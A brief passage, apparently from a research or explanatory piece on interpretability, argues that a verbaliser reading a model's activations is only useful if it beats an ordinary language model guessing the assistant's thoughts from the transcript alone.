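The text-only comparison matters even more here, because a verbaliser is a language model and may guess well from the text. Researchers could give an ordinary language model the transcript up to the same token and ask it what the assistant is probably thinking. If its guesses matched the facts as often as the verbaliser's descriptions did, reading the activations would have added nothing.
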